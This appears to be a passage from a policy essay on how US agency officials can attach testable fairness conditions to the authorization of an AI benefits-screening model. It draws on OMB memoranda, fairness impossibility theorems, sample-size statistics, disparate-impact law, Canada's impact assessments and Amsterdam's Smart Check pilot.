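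An outside challenge is less likely because OMB states that the memorandum gives the public no rights, so a claimant could not use it to demand a fairness term. In practice, therefore, the CIO can go as far as the agency's leadership will tolerate.

### The duty that OMB removed

The CIO would not have needed most of this argument under the previous AI policy. OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as M-24-10, told officials to enforce the AI practices through existing mechanisms wherever possible, such as the authorization to operate. Agencies also had to incorporate the independent evaluation of an AI system into a release or oversight process, such as the authorization. The memo directed Chief AI Officers to help authorizing officials evaluate authorizations "based on risks from the use of AI."

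Agencies had until December 1, 2024 to put the practices in place. OMB replaced the memorandum with M-25-21 on April 3, 2025, so the duty was in full force for about four months. M-25-21 contains none of the three provisions.

OMB may no longer have wanted authorizing officials to deal with the effects of AI on the public, which would fit the new statement that the two processes are separate. It may also have been shortening the document. Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, put the old version at about 14,700 words and the new one at about 9,700. They say it is often hard to tell whether OMB cut a passage because it disagreed with it or because it seemed unnecessary. This conclusion is cautious even though Friedler contributed to the 2024 memorandum and had a reason to see the cuts as hostile.

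Either explanation accounts for the loss of the duty, but the official still has the power to attach terms about fairness. The official could already attach terms under the current version of the Authorize step, which NIST wrote in 2018, more than five years before M-24-10. OMB would have had to forbid terms about fairness to remove that power, and it did not.

### What OMB kept and dropped on fairness, notice and opting out

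OMB also changed the practices themselves. The 2024 memorandum had two categories, "safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting" AI, with extra practices for the second. The claims model would have been rights-impacting because it affects access to a government benefit. In 2025, OMB merged the two categories into high-impact AI, with one set of practices.

| Subject | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
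|---|---|---|
| Benefit and risk | Agencies should not use the AI unless its benefits meaningfully outweigh its risks | Agencies document the expected benefit and the potential impacts |
| Comparing groups | Agencies test for significant differences in performance between demographic groups, and consider whether other data act as a proxy for a protected characteristic | Agencies describe any data about protected classes and document effects on civil rights |
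| Reducing harm | Agencies reduce disparities that lead to unlawful discrimination or harmful bias, or that decrease equity | Agencies make "appropriate mitigations" and describe planned measures against harms such as unlawful discrimination |
| Stopping | Agencies stop using the AI for decisions if they cannot adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination | Agencies stop using the AI if proper risk mitigation is not possible |
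| Public record | A public inventory of AI uses, in plain language | A public inventory, with no plain-language rule |
| Notice to individuals | Agencies tell people about AI in a service that is likely to affect them, and notify them of an adverse decision that results from it | No requirement |
| Opting out | A human alternative where practicable, with an exception for fraud detection | Only in pilots, when possible |
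| Appeals | Timely human consideration and a possible remedy, where practicable | Timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate |
| Consultation | Agencies consult affected communities and ask for public feedback where appropriate | Agencies offer users and the public a way to give feedback, where appropriate |

The loss of the proxy check matters for the claims model. People with several jobs are not a protected class, but they may belong to one more often than other claimants do. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that members of one ethnic group make up 8,000 (half) of the 16,000 people with several jobs and 12,000 (15%) of the 80,000 with one. The model wrongly flags 800 of the 8,000 and 240 of the 12,000, which is 5.2% of the group, compared with 2.8% of everyone else.

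The model has no data on ethnicity, yet it wrongly delays members of this group almost twice as often as other people. In 2024, OMB would have required the agency to look for this difference. Today the agency may look for it, and a careful one would, but a short description of the data could satisfy the requirement.

OMB's 2024 rules required tests for "significant disparities" but gave no figure, so the CIO or somebody else would still have had to choose how large a gap the agency could accept.

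Friedler and Selbst think the weaker wording on discrimination was probably deliberate. The words "equity" and "bias" are gone, and the remaining text concerns discrimination that is already illegal. An agency that does very little can still call its mitigations "appropriate."

Friedler and Selbst also point to Executive Order 14281 (2025), in which President Trump rejected disparate impact as a theory of discrimination. Disparate impact means that a rule that looks neutral falls much more heavily on a protected group, which roughly describes the gap between the 5.2% and the 2.8%. They say that the order misstates the law, but an agency's lawyers may follow it anyway, and then a term that depends on discrimination law will not last long. The CIO would be safer with a term about valid claims that the agency pays late, because late payment is a failure of the program whichever group suffers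 it.

The individual notice is probably the most important loss for a claimant. The 2024 rule required one for decisions such as denying benefits or finding fraud, and it had to include a way to contact the agency and information on any right to appeal. In a March 2025 coalition letter, the ACLU (2025) asked OMB to keep both the plain-language inventory and the notices to people negatively affected by AI. OMB kept the inventory but dropped the notices. It still expects agencies to offer an appeal, but people who do not know that a model delayed their payment are less likely to appeal or to know what to object to.

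Other laws may still require a notice when the agency denies a claim. They are less likely to cover a delay, or to require the agency to mention the model.

The opt-out was less valuable in this case. In 2024, OMB exempted AI that an agency uses solely to prevent, detect or investigate fraud, because people committing fraud would opt out. If the claims model only looked for fraud, claimants could not have avoided it even then. If it also looked for honest mistakes, the exemption might not have applied, but the Chief AI Officer could still have waived the opt-out by showing that a human alternative would be less fair or that the opt-out would impose undue hardship on the agency.

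Friedler and Selbst found the continuity more striking than the changes, given how hostile the new administration was to the old one's AI policy. The definition of AI is the same, the list of covered uses is similar, and agencies must still stop high-impact uses that do not comply. Friedler and Selbst suggest that any government needs a document of this kind to turn broad principles into action across many agencies.

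### Whether the official knows enough to set such terms

A CIO may have spent a career on networks and databases without ever deciding how often a model may be wrong about people. Limiting how much a model's results may differ between two groups is also partly a choice about who should bear the mistakes. The director of claims is better placed to make that choice, and will have to explain it if claimants complain.

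Requiring fairness as a condition of authorization could also make a bad process worse. Carroll reports that people describe the authorization process as ineffective, slow and duplicative. If the CIO's staff repeat the fairness analysis the program office has just finished, claimants may wait longer for a better system and gain nothing from the repetition. OMB wants agencies' AI policies to contain no more requirements than necessary, so an unnecessary second review would be easy to challenge.

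In a trade magazine, Stempfley, Letteer and Sienkiewicz (2026) take a broader view of the job, calling the authorizing official a "mission-risk executive" rather than "simply a bureaucratic signature." All three are former officials who held senior technology posts in the Defense Department or the armed forces, and Letteer was an authorizing official for the Marine Corps. Their article supports the view that the official should think about the mission as a whole, but it is about critical systems in contested environments, where the mission usually fails because of an attack or an outage. Experience with those systems does not prepare an official to judge false positive rates.

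CIOs already accept risks that they could not assess alone, which weakens the objection that they lack expertise. Few of them could test the encryption of claimants' bank details, so they rely on an assessor. They could rely on a statistician and civil rights staff in the same way. M-24-10 had the Chief AI Officer provide this help, and an agency can keep the arrangement in its own policy even though OMB no longer requires it.

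The claims agency could have one official choose the limit and another enforce it. Suppose the director of claims accepts the 10% rate for the first office but wants it below 4% before the model goes to a region. The director writes this in the impact assessment, and the independent reviewer comments on whether the agency can measure it. The CIO copies the limit into the terms, and the regional stage does not begin unless the rate is below 4%.

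Putting the limit in the authorization is better than leaving it only in the impact assessment. The assessment has a schedule for reassessment, but its acceptance of risk need not expire. The authorization for the first office ends on June 30, so somebody has to look at the result by then.

Different terms call for different amounts of power and knowledge. For the claims system, they compare roughly like this:

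| Possible term | Does the CIO have the power? | Does the CIO have a duty to impose it? | Who has the knowledge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The package must contain the AI impact assessment | Yes; NIST lets the official request more information | No | The CIO can check this alone |
| The flagging runs only while the minimum practices are in place | Yes; the agency must stop a noncompliant use anyway | No, although the agency must comply | Chief AI Officer |
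| The false positive rate for people with several jobs must stay below a limit | Probably, as a risk to individuals and to the mission | No | Director of claims, statisticians, civil rights staff |
| The agency tells claimants when the model delays their payment | Probably, and more clearly if the privacy official treats it as a privacy matter | No, unless another law requires notice | Privacy and legal staff, caseworkers |

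The first two terms are easy to defend but do little for claimants by themselves. The last two would do more, but someone has to turn each into a number or an instruction that an assessor can check.

### Why "unbiased AI" is a different requirement

OMB's December 2025 memorandum on "unbiased AI principles," M-26-04, also uses the word "bias," but with a different meaning. It carries out the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* and concerns the output that users get from large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.

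OMB takes two principles from the order, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Truth-seeking means the model should answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Ideological neutrality means the model should be nonpartisan, and its developer should not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into its answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

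Agencies apply these principles through contracts. Every new solicitation or order for a large language model must include terms on compliance. At a minimum, the agency asks the vendor for an acceptable use policy, user guidance, a way to report outputs that violate the principles, and a document summarizing the model, system or data. For some uses, the agency may want more, such as the vendor's own tests for political bias. One such test would compare the model's answers to pairs of prompts on political topics.

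The memorandum gives agencies a strong way to enforce these terms. OMB tells them to state in the contract that the relevant requirements are material to eligibility and payment. If the vendor then refuses to correct a violation, the agency can terminate the contract for default. An authorization binds the system owner inside the agency, not the vendor, so the CIO can order the flagging turned off but cannot make the vendor repair the model.

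Hickok (2026) criticizes the memorandum for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The memorandum's text supports both criticisms. Under the memorandum, agencies mostly request documents that the vendor or developer wrote, and they need not repeat the vendor's tests. They should amend existing contracts "to the extent practicable," and at the latest before using an option to extend them. A contract with two years left on its current term could therefore stay unchanged until the memorandum has nearly expired.

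The claims model could satisfy both principles, truthfulness and neutrality, and still have false positive rates of 2% for one group and 10% for another. Those principles concern the content of an answer, not whether one group receives wrong answers more often than another. The model only returns a score. It is not a large language model, so the memorandum would not normally apply to it anyway.

The difference would also appear in the chatbot that shares the claims system, and M-26-04 does cover that chatbot if the agency bought it. Suppose the chatbot correctly answers 98% of questions about benefits in English but only 88% in Spanish. It could be entirely nonpartisan in both languages, yet Spanish speakers would get wrong answers six times as often. OMB comes close to this problem once, when it says that agencies will sometimes need benchmarks that compare a model's performance across languages.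 Those benchmarks are part of the optional additional information, and OMB does not limit the gap between languages.

The agency could use the method without adopting the principles. If the contract made the 4% limit for people with several jobs material to payment, the vendor would have a reason to help meet it. The CIO's term would control whether the system runs, and the contract would give the agency a claim against the vendor, which can repair the model. The authorization and the contract should use the same figure and test, or the vendor may comply with the contract while the system stays off.

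### An authorization designed for ethical questions

Another approach is to have assessors consider fairness, so that the CIO does not have to add it at the end. Pittman and Schaefer (2025), in *Toward a responsible and ethical authorization to operate*, present an instrument for doing this in a case study from AI consulting. They observe that the ordinary authorization focuses on security and serves as evidence that a technology meets security norms. Their instrument brings principles of ethical and responsible AI into assessors' decisions.

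This description of the authorization is a little too narrow, because the official may sign even if the system fails some controls. But it fairly describes what assessors usually examine. If they never collect evidence about how the system affects people, the official's wider responsibility for individuals has little practical effect.

Pittman and Schaefer explain the instrument's design, describe the practices that emerged from their work on it, and warn of pitfalls in the decisions it supports. They leave continuous monitoring and new ethical measures to a future version. The lack of continuous monitoring would be a serious gap for the claims agency, because both the model and the mix of claims can change.

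An instrument of this sort could also fail because of how an agency scores it. If assessors add up points for security, privacy and fairness, strong encryption could offset the 10% false positive rate. If they ask only whether the team has "considered fairness," almost every team will answer yes. The agency would do better to ask for each group's error rate and require a separate decision on it.

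The case study shows only that people working in AI consulting could design an authorization around a wider set of principles. A single case cannot show that federal officials who used the instrument would refuse harmful systems more often, or that two assessors would give the same system the same result. An agency could test this by giving the same ten packages to two groups of assessors, one with the instrument and one without, and seeing which group noticed more of the known problems.

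The instrument would not change the legal position either. A better form can show the CIO the 2% and the 10%, but the CIO would still have to decide whether the gap was a reason to limit the system.

### How Canada ties approval to impact

Canada's federal government combined these decisions in a different way. Under its 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a department that wants to use an automated decision system first completes a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The answers produce a score that places the system at one of four levels. The level determines what the department must do and who must approve the system.

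According to Friedler and Selbst, some of the questions are about the use, such as whether the stakes are very high, and some are about the setting, such as health, employment or social assistance. Others cover what the system can do, how easily the department could reverse a decision, and how much the system threatens people's rights and freedoms. Two further pages have questions about measures to reduce the risk, and good answers there lower the score.

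As the level rises, so do the requirements for peer review, inequality, notice, human oversight, explanation, training and documentation. The approval rises too:

| Impact level | Who approves the system in Canada | Rough US counterpart for the claims model |
|---|---|---|
| I and II | The assistant deputy minister responsible for the program | A senior executive above the director of claims |
| III | The head of the department | The agency head |
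| IV | The Treasury Board | OMB |

In the US, OMB wants officials to accept AI risk at the lowest appropriate level and does not say that the level should rise with the possible harm. In Canada, by contrast, a system that could do great damage needs approval from the Treasury Board, which is outside the department that wants the system and senior enough to refuse a project that a minister has announced.

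The Canadian method also handles fairness, notice and explanation in the same process as approval. The impact level would already determine what the program must do about inequality and what it must tell claimants, so the benefits agency would not have to debate whether the CIO may ask about the gap between groups.

However, the score gives departments an incentive to aim for a lower level. Friedler and Selbst note that they can do this by trading one kind of risk or safeguard against another, and that the written explanations do not affect the score. If the claims model scored just above the line for Level III, the agency could add staff training and better data checks to bring it down to Level II and avoid asking the department head for approval. These changes might be worthwhile, but the false positive rates could still be 2% and 10%.

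The answers also depend on judgment. If an agency calls a delayed payment reversible, regardless of what the family lost while waiting, the model looks less harmful and a less senior person approves it.

In the United States, an agency cannot make up for doing poorly on one minimum practice by doing well on another. An agency that has tested its model thoroughly must still arrange human oversight, unless the Chief AI Officer grants a waiver. Friedler and Selbst suggest that Canada gives up some of this consistency for a simpler assessment that departments may be more willing to complete, but they do not say which approach is better.

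Canada does more to let outsiders check the answers in impact assessments, because departments have to publish them. US agencies publish an inventory of their AI uses and summaries of their waivers, but OMB does not require them to publish the assessments. A claimants' group in Canada could read that a department had called a delay easily reversible and object, but a similar group in the United States might never see that answer.

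A US agency could adopt the rising levels of approval without a change in OMB policy, because OMB left agencies to decide which level is "appropriate." The claims agency could let the director of claims accept the risk for up to 3,000 claims, but require a deputy agency head to accept it for a region and the agency head to accept it for all 100,000. Counting claims is cruder than Canada's questionnaire because it ignores how much harm each mistake does. But a program office would find a claim count much harder to lower than a questionnaire score, which it could reduce by answering a question differently.

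## Writing a fairness condition that can be tested

Suppose the CIO writes "the system shall be fair" into the authorization. One assessor compares false positive rates, finds 2% for one group and 10% for the other, and fails the model. Another checks how often a flag is correct, finds 47% for both groups, and passes it. Neither assessor has made a mistake, because the condition leaves each of them to decide what to compare, for which groups, on how many claims, and how large a gap is acceptable.

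A very similar dispute arose over COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016, the news organization ProPublica reported that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to be rated high-risk. The company behind COMPAS replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, analyzed the records of 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and found that both sides' figures were correct.

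### What each measure compares, and whose complaint it answers

Selection rates are equal when the model flags the same share of claims from every group. Requiring equal rates addresses a group's complaint that its members are suspected more often than other people, but it ignores whether the suspicion is justified. Chouldechova considers this measure well suited to hiring and admissions but hard to justify for predicting crime.

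Equal error rates mean that the model is wrong equally often in each group, both for sound claims and for claims that need a check. The false positive rate is the share of sound claims that the model flags. If it is higher in one group, people in that group who filed correctly can complain that they were more likely to have to wait for their money. The false negative rate is the share of claims needing a check that the model misses. If it is lower in one group, people in that group can object that the agency catches their errors but lets the same errors through for others.

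Equal precision means the same share of flags is correct in each group. If flags are correct 60% of the time for one group and 30% for another, a flagged person in the second group is suspected on weaker evidence. Caseworkers also have a reason to take a flag less seriously when the person is in the second group.

### Why the claims model cannot satisfy everyone

Suppose a model screens 1,000 claims from each of two groups. In group A, 300 claims need checking, and in group B, 100 do. In both groups, the model flags 60% of the claims that need checking, and 60% of its flags are correct.

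| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that need checking | 300 | 100 |
| Right flags | 180 | 60 |
| Wrong flags | 120 | 40 |
| Sound claims | 700 | 900 |
| False positive rate | 17.1% | 4.4% |

The model has equal precision and misses equally many of the claims it should catch, yet a person in group A with a sound claim is almost four times as likely to face a delay. Chouldechova shows that this follows from an identity:

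FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, PPV (positive predictive value) is the precision, and p is the base rate, the share of claims that need checking. The identity follows from these definitions. The model correctly flags p × (1 − FNR) of all claims. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, or two wrong flags for every three correct ones in the example. Multiplying these two quantities gives the wrong flags as a share of all claims, and dividing by 1 − p, the share of claims that are sound, gives the FPR.

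If precision and the false negative rate are the same in both groups, only p/(1 − p) can differ. It is 0.43 for group A and 0.11 for group B, which accounts for the whole gap in false positive rates. In Broward County, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. A score with equal precision and equal false negative rates would therefore have had a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants.

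The same could be true of the benefits agency's 2% and 10%. Suppose each group files 2,000 claims that need checking, and in each group the model catches 1,400 of them and wrongly flags 1,600 other claims. Precision is then 47% in both groups, as the second assessor found. The base rate is 11% among people with several jobs and 2.4% among people with one, and this difference alone produces the fivefold gap. That doesn't make the gap acceptable. A person with three part-time jobs and a sound claim doesn't deserve a higher risk of paying rent late because other people with several jobs made mistakes.

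Each way of closing the gap between A and B has a cost:

- **Flag more of group B.** To reach a rate of 17.1%, the agency would have to wrongly flag 154 people in group B instead of 40. Nobody in group A would gain anything, and only 28% of group B's flags would be right.
- **Flag fewer of group A.** At the same precision, a rate of 4.4% would mean catching only 47 of the 300 claims that need checking.
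- **Flag 200 claims in each group.** At least half the flags in group B would be wrong even if the model were perfect, because only 100 of its claims need checking.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem about three conditions on scores that express a probability. The first, calibration within groups, means that among people in each group who score 30%, 30% have the trait in question. The other two require the average score to be equal across groups, one among people who have the trait and the other among people who don't. A score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the trait is equally common in each group. The theorem applies to caseworkers' judgments as much as to software, so returning to the old process does not avoid the conflict.

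### How much room the theorem leaves

An agency can allow a small gap between groups on each measure instead of requiring exact equality. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) found that a tolerance of 5 percentage points allowed many combinations of error rates and precision, as long as the groups' base rates differed by less than about 20 points. On five real datasets, including Ukrainian school exams and Taiwanese loans, they could often select a set of people that met all the limits without losing precision.

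This is encouraging, but less so for rare outcomes. In one of the Ukrainian exams, the base rates were only 4% for girls and 11% for boys, and no selection of any size was acceptable. The experiments also picked people using their known outcomes, so they show whether an acceptable selection exists. A model that has to predict the outcomes may not find it.

The base rates of groups A and B are 20 points apart, which is at the edge of the range. If precision is 65% in A and 60% in B, the model can keep all three gaps within 5 points only if it catches at most about 34% of the claims that need checking in A and 39% in B. If precision is 75% in A and 70% in B, those limits rise to about 55% and 60%. A more accurate model eases the conflict, and so does flagging fewer people, which usually raises precision.

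A tolerance of 5 points is also loose when errors are rare. It would allow false positive rates of 2% and 7%, even though people in one group would be three and a half times as likely to wait. *No-Free-Fairness* (2026) measures unfairness as a ratio of risks partly because a ratio stays meaningful for rare events. But a ratio can be erratic when errors are few, and an agency can improve it by treating the better-off group worse. A limit on each group's rate avoids both problems.

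Some philosophers reply that most of these measures have little to do with fairness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes Brian Hedden's argument that only calibration within groups is necessary for fairness. Hedden imagines people who each carry a coin with a known chance of landing heads and are assigned to one of two rooms. Scoring each person by that chance seems perfectly fair, yet the error rates will differ between the rooms if the coins do. According to a reply summarized by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the other measures are not necessary in every case, but Hedden's argument does not carry over to most automated decision systems now in use. That seems right for the claims model, because nobody knows a claimant's true chance of having made an error, and the data behind the estimate come from investigators who looked harder at some people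 than at others.

Deborah Hellman takes a middle position, treating an unequal balance between the two kinds of error as a sign of possible unfairness that needs explaining. Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, weaken calibration to a condition that can be met alongside equal error rates. An agency that adopted this weaker condition would have to explain to claimants why the part of calibration it gave up did not matter.

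Other critics say that the measures leave out what happens after the flag. If a flag brought a phone call offering help with the form, few people would mind a false positive. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) finds that equal error rates and equal precision can coexist when people respond to how a system classifies them, but only if the same classification has different consequences for different groups. It would be hard to defend a rule that made flagged people wait three weeks in one group and one week in another. The benefits agency could more simply pay everyone on time and check flagged claims afterward. It would lose some money it could not recover, but a wrong flag would do much less harm in either group.

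The agency also can't solve the problem by adding more measures. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves that groups can still differ after a model passes any finite checklist of fairness criteria. A condition should therefore state only what its test can show, for example, that the false positive rate for people with several jobs is below 4%.

### How many claims the comparison needs

Small samples cannot distinguish small gaps from chance. To compare two false positive rates, p₁ and p₂, an assessor needs roughly this many sound claims from each group:

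n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the rates are equal. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists. Telling 5% from 7% takes about 2,200 sound claims per group, while the wider gap between 2% and 10% takes about 135.

The first office will handle 3,000 claims, including about 2,400 sound ones from people with one job but only 480 from people with several. With those numbers, the test would miss a gap between rates of 5% and 7% almost two times in three. If the authorization required only "no statistically significant difference," the agency could improve its chances of passing by testing fewer claims.

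The condition should instead require the agency to show that the rate is below the limit. Suppose the limit is 4% and the assessor tests 2,500 sound claims from people with several jobs. With 83 wrong flags or fewer, the assessor can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 4%. A model with a true rate of 3% would pass about five times in six. A model at 3.5% would usually fail although it meets the limit, and the agency could improve its chances only by testing more claims or getting a better model. (The 3/n rule from the earlier discussion of risk tolerance covers only tests with no errors at all.)

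### Groups the data hide and labels that mislead

The agency knows from the claim form how many employers a claimant had, but it may have no record of the claimant's race or ethnicity. It could ask a sample of claimants to volunteer the information, match its files with another agency's where the law permits, or estimate ethnicity from names and addresses. Estimates tend to make the gap between groups look smaller than it is. If the true rates are 2% and 10%, and a fifth of the people in each estimated group really belong to the other, the assessor will measure 3.6% and 8.4%, a ratio of about 2.3 instead of 5.

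Small groups are also hard to test. Even if none of a group's sound claims is wrongly flagged, it needs at least 74 of them to show with 95% confidence that its rate of wrong flags is below 4%. Women over 60 with several jobs in one county may never reach that number. Bell and colleagues point out that base rates differ at least as much between such combined groups as between the broad ones, and usually more, so the fairness measures also conflict more sharply. The agency can pool several years of claims, or have someone read every wrong flag in the group and look for a common cause. It should not report "no disparity found" for a group it could not test.

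The most awkward problem is deciding which claims are sound. If the agency relies on its own investigators' findings, their mistakes can make the model look more accurate than it is. Suppose the model wrongly flags 100 of 1,000 sound claims, and investigators who distrust people with several jobs wrongly uphold 30 of those flags. The agency will record 70 wrong flags among 970 sound claims, a rate of 7.2% instead of 10%. It could reduce this error by using reviewers who don't know which claims the model flagged. They would still see the list of employers in each file, so the agency should also check whether two reviewers agree on the same claim.

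Reviewing unflagged claims is slow. At half an hour a file, 5,000 files would take 2,500 hours, more than a year's work for one person. When nearly all claims are sound, the assessor can avoid most of this work by reviewing the flagged claims, mixed with a smaller number of unflagged ones so that reviewers cannot guess which were flagged. A few missed errors among the unflagged claims would hardly change the rate.

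### What discrimination law allows in 2026

Much of the recent legal change concerns Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which prohibits discrimination based on race, color or national origin in programs that receive federal money. Title VI would apply to a state office that ran the benefit with a federal grant. A federal agency's own decisions fall mainly under the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. The Supreme Court held in *Washington v. Davis* (1976) that an unequal effect alone does not violate it, so a claimant would have to prove that the agency intended to discriminate. Unlike Title VI, the Rehabilitation Act, which prohibits disability discrimination, also covers programs that federal agencies run themselves.

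The federal government has been abandoning disparate impact as a ground for liability for recipients of federal money. After the April 2025 executive order, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission told its investigators in September to close all pending disparate-impact charges, according to Hunton's *Disparate Impact in Name Only*. The Justice Department removed the theory from its Title VI rules on December 10, 2025, citing "serious statutory and constitutional concerns" in the Federal Register (2025). The Labor Department's change took effect on July 2, 2026, according to National Law Review's *Title VI Shift* (2026), and the Education Department's followed on July 24. The U.S. Department of Transportation has issued a similar rule.

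Private lawsuits will not fill the gap because the Supreme Court decided in 2001 that individuals cannot sue to enforce the Justice Department's disparate-impact rules under Title VI, as National Law Review's *DOJ Eliminates Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI* (2026) explains. State law may still protect people. In Higher Ed Dive's *Education Department rescinds disparate impact regulations*, the head of the National School Boards Association says the federal change does not override state laws or the Constitution.

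None of this prohibits an agency from measuring results by group. Hunton notes that federal agencies still use such statistics to build cases of intentional discrimination. Pillsbury, a law firm, notes that in July 2025 the attorney general recommended that recipients of federal money evaluate the racial impact of neutral criteria, which seems at odds with the December rule. An agency that never measures its results may avoid finding an embarrassing disparity, but it will have no data to defend itself with if someone accuses it of intentional discrimination.

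The Constitution restricts how an agency may correct unequal error rates more than how it may measure them. The easiest correction is often to flag each group at a different score. The philosopher Robert Long argues for separate thresholds where errors harm one group more than another. If the groups are racial, though, a federal agency would have to show that the thresholds were narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, under the Supreme Court's decision in *Adarand Constructors v. Peña* (1995). Very few racial classifications pass that test. Separate thresholds for men and women face a somewhat less demanding test.

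The number of employers a person has is not a protected trait, so the agency would need only a rational reason to treat people differently because of it. The agency could drop the number of employers from the model, choose a model with a smaller gap, or even set a higher threshold for people with several jobs. If it did any of these to change the results for an ethnic group, an opponent might argue that the choice was based on race. The record should therefore give the actual reason, that the agency pays too many people with several jobs late.

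### Amsterdam's attempt

Amsterdam tried to build a fair model, called Smart Check, for much the same task, and it documented the effort unusually well. Smart Check screened welfare applications and marked those that deserved an investigation. The city wanted to conduct fewer investigations and find a real problem in a larger share of them. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer people in debt collection.

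City staff trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. They chose a type of model whose workings people can follow, gave it 15 characteristics, such as a person's assets and earlier benefits, and left out sex, nationality and age. According to the Municipality of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch register of government algorithms, one employee would check whether a flagged application needed investigating, another would investigate, and a third would make the final decision.

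The training data had a weakness the claims agency would recognize. In *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, Lighthouse Reports found that more than half of the training cases were labeled "investigation worthy," whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. The city also admitted that the label was open to interpretation.

To measure fairness, the city chose the false positive share, the number of people wrongly flagged as a percentage of everyone in the group. It differs from the false positive rate, which leaves out people whose applications did need investigating. The original model's results show how much the choice matters:

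| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures, but flags were more likely to be wrong for Dutch applicants. The figures imply that, by the city's own labels, about 60% of non-Dutch applicants and 47% of Dutch applicants needed investigating. Because these rates differed, the measures were bound to conflict.

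The city had tested this model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and had staff reinvestigate the flagged ones with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The city also tested its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do, and found roughly the opposite pattern, with caseworkers more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

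To correct the model, data scientists reweighted the training cases. Among applications that had deserved investigation, they gave more weight to those from Western nationals and less to those from non-Western nationals. Among the rest, they did the reverse. This weakened the link in the data between non-Western nationality and deserving investigation, and the gap in false positive share almost disappeared. But the gap between parents and other applicants grew, and the city had not tested for that. In the United States, reweighting by race or national origin would probably invite a constitutional challenge, even if the finished model applied one threshold to everyone.

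In 2023, the city ran the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 live applications. The bias reversed, with women now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. The model also sent more people to investigators than before and was hardly any better than caseworkers at finding applications with real problems. Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold for flagging was too low, which the city could easily have fixed, but has no such simple explanation for the reversal.

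Chance may explain part of the difference. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men. Even if the model treated both sexes alike, a difference of at least 22% would appear in about one in 13 pilots. The result is therefore weak evidence of bias, but it is also far from the evidence of fairness that the city wanted before going further.

Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a consulting firm. Pulitzer Center reports that Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted perhaps another 12 months of testing, although he conceded that the city could not say for certain that the model did not discriminate. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city, thought the idea was wrong from the start because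 no technical correction could make it legitimate to judge people by data on others' past behavior. In March 2022, a council representing welfare recipients had asked the city to drop the project, arguing that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, had a different reason to be uneasy about the outcome. By stopping, the city went back to caseworkers whose decisions it had also found to be biased. This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats the old process as neutral. But the pilot had not shown that Smart Check was better than the caseworkers, so the city had little evidence of a benefit to justify the risk of continuing.

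### A condition for the claims model

The agency can now write a condition for the regional stage. OMB already requires a plan to discontinue high-impact AI that does not perform "at an appropriate level," and the condition would specify that level as a number.

| Part | Wording | Who should decide it |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | The share of sound claims that the model flags | Director of claims, after consulting claimants and caseworkers |
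| Groups | Claimants with two or more employers in the past year, and claimants with one | Director of claims, after the same consultation |
| Threshold | Below 4% for people with several employers and below 3% for people with one | Director of claims; the agency head before national use |
| Doubt | The agency must show each result with 95% confidence; an unclear result counts as a failure | Director of claims and CIO |
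| Sample | 2,500 sound claims per group, drawn at random from claims decided after the vendor finished training; at most 83 wrong flags for several employers and 60 for one | Statistician |
| Assessor | A reviewer outside the program office and the vendor, who judges each claim without seeing the flag | CIO |
| Frequency | Before the region starts, after any retraining and every 12 months, with a smaller check after three months of live use | CIO and statistician |
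| Failure | The flagging stays off in the region, or goes off if it has started; another attempt requires a changed model and a new sample | Director of claims and CIO |
| Also reported | Precision, missed claims, and false positive rates by race, sex, age and parenthood where the data allow, with no pass mark | Civil rights staff |

The limit for people with one employer keeps the agency from closing the gap by delaying more of them. The condition lists other groups because Amsterdam's correction for nationality made things worse for parents. These groups have no pass mark, since some will be too small to test and a racial target could create the legal problem described above. A large gap should still lead someone to look for the cause.

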